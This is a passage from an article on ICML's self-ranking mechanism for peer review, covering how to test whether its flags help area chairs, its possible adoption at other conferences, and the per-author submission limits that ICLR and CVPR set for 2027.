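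An experiment on ranking length could show whether prolific authors benefit more. To learn whether the flags improve decisions, ICML would also need to hide a random subset of them from area chairs and compare how often area chairs recruited reviewers, changed their recommendations or accepted papers that later proved influential. Otherwise, it would be hard to separate the effect of the flags from the effect of the low confidence and disagreement that often accompany them.

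Weijie Su invented the mechanism, helped run its first deployment and is running the experiment, so an analysis by outsiders would be valuable. He has since become one of the five program chairs of ICML 2027 (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*).

Other conferences could adopt self-rankings fairly easily, because OpenReview can already collect them. Su and colleagues would like to test the mechanism at venues including NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI. ICML combined self-rankings with measures against excessive submissions. Agarwal and colleagues required authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, and warned that splitting work into many thin papers could lead to the rejection of all of an author's submissions. That rule should also discourage authors from adding filler papers to lengthen their rankings.

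Two other large conferences have responded to the growth in submissions with per-author limits for 2027. ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, or one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, allows each author 25 papers, and at most one of those can have no author whose publication record qualifies them to review.

These limits would barely shorten the longest rankings, since only seven authors at ICML 2023 had 20 or more papers. But if ICLR added self-rankings under its current rules, no new author could submit a ranking, while established authors could rank up to 20 papers.
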